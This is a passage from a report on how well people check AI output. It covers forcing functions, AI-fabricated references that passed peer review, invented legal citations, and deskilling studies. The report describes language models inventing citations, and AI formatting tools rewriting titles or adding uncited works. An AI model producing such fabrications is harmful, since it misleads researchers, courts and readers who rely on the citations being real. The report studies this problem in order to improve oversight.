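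People who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a higher threshold for agreeing than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Answering first did not make them slower.

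Answering first replaces one anchor with another, because people become attached to their own answer, as they did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. The EduPanel experts also rated first, and few changed their ratings in either direction. Answering first suits work in which missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion. It could easily make the results worse where the AI is much more accurate than the person.

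Before opening a 30-page draft of a market report, an analyst could spend five minutes noting the growth rate, main risks and conclusion they expect, which is more practical than writing a full report for comparison. The list could help most with omissions, because the analyst would more easily notice that an expected risk is missing. An expert would get more from this than a newcomer, who might have nothing to put on the list.

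That is a guess based on how specialists read, because none of these experiments gave experts and novices the same task in both orders. That comparison would also test whether the specialists in the medical experiments caught more mistakes mainly because they started from a better answer.

### Making people stop and think

Answering first is one cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them with 199 people. In one design, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait for it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion with an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

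The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for a company that wants its staff to use the software. People who like effortful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") also benefited more, although they perhaps needed the least encouragement.

Need for cognition is different from expertise, since a novice may enjoy hard problems more than an expert does. Making people think helps only if they know enough to reach a better answer that way.

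*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites later research that gives reasons for caution. When 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. By that standard, the heat-pump analyst could benefit from an explanation that cites a page in the national statistics, but not from three more paragraphs on why growth is strong.

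*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests the idea on tasks closer to office work. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first produced a plan, which they had to review. A forcing function called Assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, but participants found another version, called What-If, more helpful.

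If an AI plans to forecast heat pump sales by extending the last three years of growth, a reader who reviews the plan can question that assumption before the AI writes 30 pages based on it. Someone who knows about the subsidy could also apply that knowledge with little effort at this stage.

In this experiment, people's cognitive disposition and familiarity with generative AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement of the AI's response. The design of the forcing function was the main influence on overreliance. The finding about familiarity concerns experience with AI and does not extend to knowledge of the subject.

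As before, people's preference for What-If did not match what worked. A company that chooses its review software by asking staff which version they find most helpful could therefore pick the wrong one.

### Replacing the wrong answer

A reviewer who decides that the AI is wrong still has to find out what is right. Many people in Steyvers and colleagues' exam-question experiments and in Lee and colleagues' survey got stuck here.

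Domain expertise should matter a great deal in getting from doubt to correction. A newcomer who distrusts the growth figure can find a better one in the national statistics, but one who senses that the forecast is too optimistic may have no idea which assumption to change. The mammogram experiment can't show how much expertise helps with correction, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong rating counted the same as one who never doubted the suggestion.

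Researchers could separate the steps by asking people to mark what they doubt, then record what they look up, and only then change the answer. They could also tell some experts and novices exactly where the error is. If the novices still produced worse corrections, the difference would have to come from revision, because both groups would have known where the error was.

Revision is also much simpler in these experiments than in a report. The EduPanel experts had only one number to change. An analyst who changes 14% to 4% also has to redo the forecast, reconsider the recommended investment and find any slide where a colleague has copied the old figure. None of these experiments measured how often people make these further changes, or whether experts make them more thoroughly than novices.

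## Fabricated references that passed expert review

At least three expert reviewers read a paper before a leading AI conference accepts it, but usually no one is specifically responsible for looking up the references. Published papers therefore show what experts miss when any of them could check the references but none is required to. Invented references are also easier to count than most AI errors, because a cited work either exists or doesn't.

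### Counts from AI conferences

The best-known count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, listed 100 fabricated references in papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which classifies the same 100 references, reports that the company's tool searched for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and staff then checked what it flagged. The tool scanned 4,841 papers, and the 100 references came from 53 of them (about 1.1%), including 13 from one paper.

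GPTZero sells software for catching fabricated references, so it has an interest in finding a large problem, and a few of its examples are weak. One is a real paper cited with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference, errors a careless person could make without AI. Other references are clearly fabricated. NeurIPS papers cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith" and by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and listed several preprints with a row of X's in place of the identifier's last digits.

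*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) reported a much higher rate, 50 of 300 papers (17%), at ICLR, another leading AI conference. These papers were still under review, and ICLR would probably have rejected most of them anyway. Only four had an average rating of 6 or more out of 10, though two of those had an 8. The reviewers had mostly noticed that the papers were weak, whether or not they had looked at the references.

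The 17% figure also doesn't hold for ICLR as a whole. GPTZero later screened more than 700,000 references in ICLR submissions. The conference's programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill (2026), for the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. That is 5% of the about 20,000 submissions, and some of the flagged references will have been genuine. The first 300 papers were probably not a typical sample.

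Academic researchers have since made their own counts. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was 0.89% between 2020 and 2024 and 1.61% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences. The share with a fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

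*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports the highest rate of fabricated references in published papers. At NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security, roughly one in 20 papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The study also found such references in award-winning papers.

| Count | Papers from 2025 | Share affected | What counted |
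|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 at NeurIPS | 1.1% | Title, authors or venue invented, confirmed by company staff |
| Xu and colleagues | 14,607 at eight conferences | 1.6% | Title untraceable or badly wrong, confirmed by hand |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 10,606 at three conferences | 2.6% | Title untraceable, confirmed by hand |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security | About 5% with two or more | Work doesn't exist, or its author list is substantially wrong |

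Much of the disagreement probably comes from the differences in the last column. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passed their check. Russinovich and colleagues counted such a reference as a failure, and GPTZero's lists contain many examples. Russinovich and colleagues' figure is also for "likely" fabrications that software identified, whereas Xu and colleagues confirmed each case by hand.

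### Inventions and ordinary mistakes

People made mistakes in references long before they used AI. To distinguish these mistakes from fabrications, Xu and colleagues first used software to find the closest match to each cited title in academic databases and on the web. The software flagged 2,530 titles that were less than 90% similar to any real one. Sixteen people then spent about a month searching for those works by hand. They found that 1,791 of the flagged references were genuine and 136 referred to real works under badly wrong titles. They could not trace the other 603.

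Even an untraceable reference doesn't necessarily come from AI. One of Xu and colleagues' examples appeared in a paper at USENIX Security 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Mistakes also spread by copying. Sixteen papers cite a well-known AI method under the same wrong title, apparently because the "cite" button on a conference website supplied it.

If the old rate of 0.89% had continued, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference. The actual number was about 235, so AI may account for about 105 of them, less than half. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found that most suspicious references were ordinary errors or valid variants. But it identified 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, and 2.3% of papers at the field's main 2026 conference had at least one.

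Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real titles and measured the share with no match each month. This share was fairly stable before ChatGPT, and they treated it as the background level of human and software error. They counted any excess above that level as fabricated by AI, without judging individual references.

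By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (preprints in biology), 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law) and 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). The steepest rise began in mid-2024. If the trend continued through December, about 147,000 fabricated references entered the four archives in 2025. Most affected papers had only a few fabricated references among many real ones, so a handful of fraudulent authors can't explain the total.

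### Two very different figures for biomedicine

In *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, also from PubMed Central. They defined a fabricated reference as one whose title corresponds to no existing publication, and found 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the trend:

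| | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

That is a sixfold rise in two years and a tenfold rise by early 2026. The "12-fold" increase cited in news reports seems to be based on fabricated references rather than on the papers containing them. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, the rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

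Both teams agree on when the rise began, but their figures differ widely. The papers in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% implies nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the highest figure for 2025 in the Lancet audit.

One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues could verify only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for published articles, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) explains. This left out more than a fifth of the references, and a made-up work is presumably less likely to have a valid identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method could instead overcount. The excess would include real works if authors have begun to cite more reports and web pages that databases don't cover, or if AI has garbled the titles of real works. The Lancet figure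 is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true rate could be many times higher.

*Nature*'s own check supports a figure well above the minimum. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, to screen a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 make up 1.6% of the sample, but the pair did not hand-check the few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky.

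### How a made-up reference gets past several experts

Naddaf and Quill examine a convincing fabricated reference that a language model produced in an experiment. Its listed first author does study the subject, the co-authors have published with her, and the journal, volume and page numbers are consistent with one another. The DOI begins like others from that journal but leads nowhere. A specialist might find the reference more believable than a newcomer would, because the names are right for the subject.

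That can't be the whole explanation, because a reference that lists its author as "Firstname Lastname" is suspicious even without a database search. The reviewers of those NeurIPS papers most likely skipped the reference list or read it inattentively. Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, and of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, and the real figures may be worse because people tend to exaggerate their own diligence.

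Reviewers have reasons for not looking up the titles of cited papers, a task that takes no expertise. Conferences ask them to use their expertise to judge whether the idea is new, whether the argument holds and whether the experiments support it.

Experts can also assume that somebody else has checked the references. In the same survey, 86 of 94 researchers said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate references, and only three said reviewers. But 39 of the 94 admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them. These researchers trust the source they copied from, while reviewers trust them to have checked it. Topaz saw the same habit after publication, telling ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected and that "most people assume someone is checking".

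Spot checks would often miss a fabricated reference. The papers in Xu and colleagues' audit had 39 references on average. If one were fabricated and four reviewers each looked up five at random, each reviewer would have a 13% chance of picking it, and there would be a 58% chance that all four missed it.

Since most papers contain no fabrication, a full check also looks like a poor use of an expert's time. At the 2025 rate of 1.61%, a reviewer would have to check about 62 papers to find one affected paper, which would take about 40 hours at a minute per reference. Reviewers who hardly ever find anything may also stop looking properly, as with rare cancers on mammograms. Russinovich and colleagues' software costs about four cents a paper, or $2.50 for all 62, although a person still has to confirm what it flags. A reviewer is probably right to spend the 40 hours on the papers' arguments instead,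 provided that someone runs the software.

### Errors that reviewers should have recognised

Reviewers have also missed AI errors within their own field. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article on stem cell research with illustrations made by the image generator Midjourney. One showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and had labels such as "dissilced" and "testtomcels". Readers mocked it online, and the journal retracted the paper within days.

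According to the publisher, a reviewer raised concerns about the figures and asked for changes, but the authors did not respond and the journal published the paper anyway. Another reviewer told the magazine *Vice* that he had assessed only the science and that the AI images were the publisher's responsibility.

A less conspicuous example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which refers to no real technique but has appeared in about two dozen papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), writing in *The Conversation*, traced the phrase to a 1950s article in which scanning software had joined words from two neighbouring columns. A translation error probably contributed, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" look almost the same. Some of the papers are older than ChatGPT, but the researchers found that modern language models also produce the phrase, so it may keep appearing.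 Anyone who uses electron microscopes should find it odd, but a reviewer reading quickly may take it for an unfamiliar method.

### What reviewers missed before AI

Medical journals tested their reviewers with planted errors decades ago. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

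Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each containing nine major errors. On average, reviewers found 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

These were faults of method, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, which journals want reviewers to find, but the reviewers still missed about 70% of them. If three reviewers each find 29% of the errors independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will notice a given error, and less if they tend to miss the same ones. The fabricated references therefore don't show that AI has broken a system that used to catch most errors.

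Some of the *BMJ* reviewers received training after the first paper, either in a workshop or from a package they worked through alone. On the second paper, both trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group found about two, as the same team had reported in 2004. Six months later, the trained groups' advantage had disappeared.

Reviewers in the two trained groups also recommended rejection more often, 92% and 84% of the time, compared with 76% for reviewers without training. Rejection was reasonable for a paper with nine major errors. But no reviewer received a sound paper, so we can't tell from the trial whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad or just more critical.

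### Whether experienced authors let fewer through

The audits contain little information about individual reviewers, but Zhao and colleagues did examine authors, comparing papers containing fabricated references with others from the same field and period. The last author, who in many sciences is the senior one, had published less before 2023 if the paper contained fabrications: about 62% fewer papers on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large teams.

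Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who know a field's literature less well find it harder to recognise a work that doesn't exist. That may be true, and would be a real benefit of domain expertise. But they also point out that younger researchers are more likely to adopt AI tools, and someone who never asks a chatbot for references has no invented ones to catch. The comparison between senior and junior authors therefore doesn't separate those who caught fabrications from those who never received any. To separate them, researchers would have to give both groups the same AI-written reference list and see what each removes.

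### An opponent in court and an academic in Sydney

Reviewers rarely look up references, but lawyers have a reason to check the other side's because a missing case helps their client. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline in New York, the claimant's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers looked them up, couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined the claimant's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

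Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material made up by AI, which had passed 500 cases by late 2025. Courts and opposing parties are therefore catching many fabrications, but we can't tell from the database what share they catch, because it leaves out those nobody noticed. The count also rises both as AI use spreads and as people become more alert to it.

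Fabricated citations are more likely to get through when the opposing side doesn't check them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two non-existent decisions. The losing side pointed them out on appeal, and the appeals court cancelled the order in 2025. Filings from prestigious firms need checking too. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had acknowledged AI-made errors in a court filing.

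Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government had no opposing party looking for errors, and the department that paid for it had little to gain from discrediting it. The invented works stayed in until Chris Rudge read the published version. He became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a law professor at his own university, not by searching for every title. The book's subject was outside her field, and he knew her work well enough to find the attribution absurd. His domain expertise caught the error, but only because the report happened to reach someone with that particular knowledge.

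The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a corrupted reference in much the same way. According to Naddaf and Quill, Google Scholar notified him that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work, but he didn't recognise the citation. One of the paper's authors said the team had checked all the references ChatGPT suggested and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

The people named in a false reference may therefore be the most reliable at detecting it. Zhao and colleagues found that when fabricated references name real researchers, those researchers tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A famous name makes the reference more plausible, but more readers also know what that person has and hasn't written. This check isn't dependable, because many fabricated references name authors who don't exist.

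### The rules of 2026 and what they have changed

Conferences have mostly responded by assigning someone to check references. ICLR (2026) rejected every submission with a confirmed fabricated reference and let authors appeal mistakes. Under its policy, as summarised in *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, detection software may flag papers for people to examine but is not sufficient evidence by itself.

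The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language technology, also rejects such papers. Its reviewers found many non-existent references during the 2026 review. But they missed others, which final checks before publication found in more than 100 accepted papers.

arXiv has no peer review, but moderators screen what people submit. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of non-existent references got past them. Authors now face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check AI-generated text, according to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University. A fabricated reference is one of the examples. The ban gives authors a reason to check that they previously lacked, since the harm from a false reference falls mainly on readers.

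Journals respond differently to fabricated references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejects such papers and bars their authors from resubmitting them. She uses plagiarism software to find suspicious references and then looks them up herself. In January 2026, she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fabricated references.

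The severity of the penalty should depend on what a false reference reveals about the rest of the paper. The NeurIPS board said the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated". *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so tolerating invented references means tolerating invented evidence. The board is right that one false background reference doesn't make a theorem false, but the objection is much stronger when the references are themselves the evidence, as in a literature review. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes that an invented reference can amount to fabricated data where citations function as data.

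Some authors give an AI system a correct reference list and ask it only to fix the format, but it rewrites titles or adds works. Automatic rejection also treats these authors the same as people who never read anything they cited, regardless of intent. However, the rule is simple to apply and only requires authors to look at the list once before they submit it.

Courts had less need for new rules. In US federal courts, lawyers who sign a filing already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments have support. The judge in *Mata* imposed the fine under that rule. Some judges have since added their own requirements, such as a statement on whether the lawyer used AI.

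There is little evidence so far on whether any of this works. The Lancet audit found the rate still rising in early 2026, but most papers published then had gone through review before the new rules. Joe Shockman, head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his software flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers. He takes this as a sign that publishers catch most of them. But the figure comes from a company that sells the software, and journals also reject many careless papers for other reasons, which keeps those papers' false references out of print too.

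Zhao and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85% of the fabricated references remained after publication. Most of these papers predate the new checks, so they provide a baseline. If screening works, that share should fall sharply for papers submitted from 2026 onwards.

Fabricated references could also become rarer with AI research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. Tay reports that these tools almost never invent references. Their remaining errors are small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support. A database search won't expose the second kind of error, which Zhao and colleagues believe is already more common than invented references. To catch it, a reviewer has to open the cited paper and understand it well enough to see that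 it doesn't support the claim.

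## Whether working with AI builds or wears down the ability to check it

People who can tell when a cited paper doesn't support a claim mostly learned this by reading papers and writing about them. An analyst who finds 14% growth odd has probably compiled growth figures many times. AI now does much of this work, so people who use it may get less of the practice that would help them check its output.

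Learners who work with AI might never acquire the skill of checking its work, and experienced people might lose it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes forming a skill from using one already formed, and notes that the same person can do both. A veteran programmer, for example, becomes a learner again when using an unfamiliar tool.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

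In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied that situation with 52 programmers. All used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a Python package for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that keeps printing while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

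The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) By a rough calculation from the published effect size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some questions tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, which is close to checking an AI's work. The gap was largest on these questions and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. That is plausible, but their preregistered plan did not include comparing types of question, and with 26 people in each group the order of the gaps could be due to chance.

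People without AI scored higher on average at every level of programming experience, though some of these groups were tiny.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
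| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The people who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who left the checking to the AI scored lowest and took longest. But these groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so programmers who were already struggling may have asked the AI for more fixes. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, says in its summary that this analysis does not establish a causal link.

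A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes, is better evidence that the kind of help matters. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. Students who got hints improved even more in practice and had no detectable loss on the exam. Because assignment was random, differences in ability or motivation are unlikely to explain these results.

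In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that learning less from each task doesn't have to mean learning less overall. Someone who learns three-quarters as much per task would learn the same amount by finishing a third more tasks. He also notes that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code, and that the others were 25% faster than people without AI. So the experiment probably understates how much time AI can save.

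Goedecke's argument is convincing for breadth of knowledge, since someone who makes more changes sees more of the code, but it is less convincing for debugging. If people learn to debug by getting stuck, doing more tasks won't make up for the lost practice when the AI keeps them from getting stuck. He also objects that GPT-4o was an old model, but it could already solve both tasks. A better model might have left people with even fewer errors to learn from.

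None of these programmers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no expertise in it to lose. They learned less from one session, and took the quiz minutes later. The experiment can't show whether the gap would remain after a month of using Trio at work.

### Less effort after ten minutes of help

Checking also takes a willingness to work through something that an AI would answer at once. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people, on whether using AI reduces that willingness. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 73% and skipped 11%.

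That comparison was unfair to the AI users. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. These rules removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, presumably because the AI had solved the problems for weaker participants. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

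The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they hadn't used the AI. That last group had no more help than the people without access, who solved 77%, so its members were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Such self-selection also weakens the comparison between asking for answers and asking for hints.

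Nobody forgets how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the lower scores more likely reflect less practice or less patience. Participants had little reason to be patient because their pay did not depend on their answers. A reviewer with a client to satisfy might try harder.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with 211 undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant. The gain is modest, since 6.7 points is a third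 of one question on a five-question test.

Contractor and Reyes also provided GPT-4o, so the choice of AI can't easily explain why the results differ from the programmers'. A likelier reason is the kind of work the AI replaced. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so they had more time for the subject itself. The programmers' assistant prevented errors they would have learned from.

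The tests also measured different things. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of facts and mechanisms, which should help people notice a false claim, much as specialists notice answers that conflict with what they know. AI could therefore help someone learn enough about heat pumps to doubt the growth figure, while giving them less practice at tracing a mistake through a spreadsheet.

A week is a short time to judge learning. Fan cites an experiment by Barcaui with 120 people. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied conventionally. The two experiments gave different people different tasks, so they do not show that the gain at one week turns into a loss by day 45. Neither experiment shows whether people who fall behind catch up once they work without AI.

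There is less evidence from office work. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's writing, including performance reviews and emails, but the improvement disappeared on later tasks without AI. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who found the same with non-technical consultants doing data science. In both cases people didn't acquire the skill AI had helped them with, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

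*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that people preparing for a bar exam learned about half a standard deviation more from a structured AI learning environment than from a plain chatbot. Because the comparison was between AI systems, it can't show whether either is better than studying without AI.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience.

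Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, on days when the software was off, they did so in 22.4%. This is a fall of six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This skill matters for checking because a doctor must search unaided to find a polyp that the AI failed to mark. The doctors in the study may have got used to waiting for marks. In their reply to letters about it, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research suggesting that doctors engage less visually with the screen when they have AI.

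The clinics were in a randomised trial that decided by date which patients had AI once the software had arrived, but nobody randomly assigned patients to the months before or after its arrival. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have caused the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. However, more of the later patients were men, in whom adenomas are more common. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

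Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. The later total leaves out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the software arrived, so the real increase was probably larger. Osmani doubts that doctors with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

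In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people may practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular work with the AI switched off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which fits their interpretation, but advanced adenomas were too rare for this result to be reassuring.

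*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian study and adenomas in the other study.

| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors, Poland | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
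| Experienced doctors, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. But nobody measured the Norwegians' unaided performance while they were using AI, so we don't know whether they lost any skill during that period.

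The two studies may not disagree. By a rough calculation, the result for experienced Norwegian doctors is compatible with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more would also hide a decline in detecting smaller ones. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have masked any harm from AI.

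The same difficulty affects a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over that time anyway. To separate that improvement from any effect of AI, researchers would need to compare these doctors over the same period with similar doctors who never used AI.

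### The supply of people who can check

Organisations could run short of capable reviewers even if no expert forgets anything. Fan describes economic models in which AI takes over the entry-level tasks that teach juniors what nobody writes down. Early studies have found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. A consultancy that hires half as many juniors now will later have about half as many partners promoted from within, even if each junior learns as much as before.

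This may be too pessimistic, since juniors who use AI might learn faster. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which AI helped customer-support agents learn. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't show what people can do alone. Experiments do measure that, but in at most about a thousand people.

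Changes in how people practise may be an early sign that AI is affecting their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a style consistent with using AI. Established programmers taking up AI did not explain the shift, so any effect on skill would appear first among newcomers. According to the paper, its tests don't show that AI caused the change.

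Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, come closest to studying what happens to people who learn their trade with AI. They compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some conventionally, and report that those trained with AI scored better on quality measures. With so few doctors and no random assignment, the gap could easily be due to differences between the doctors other than their training.

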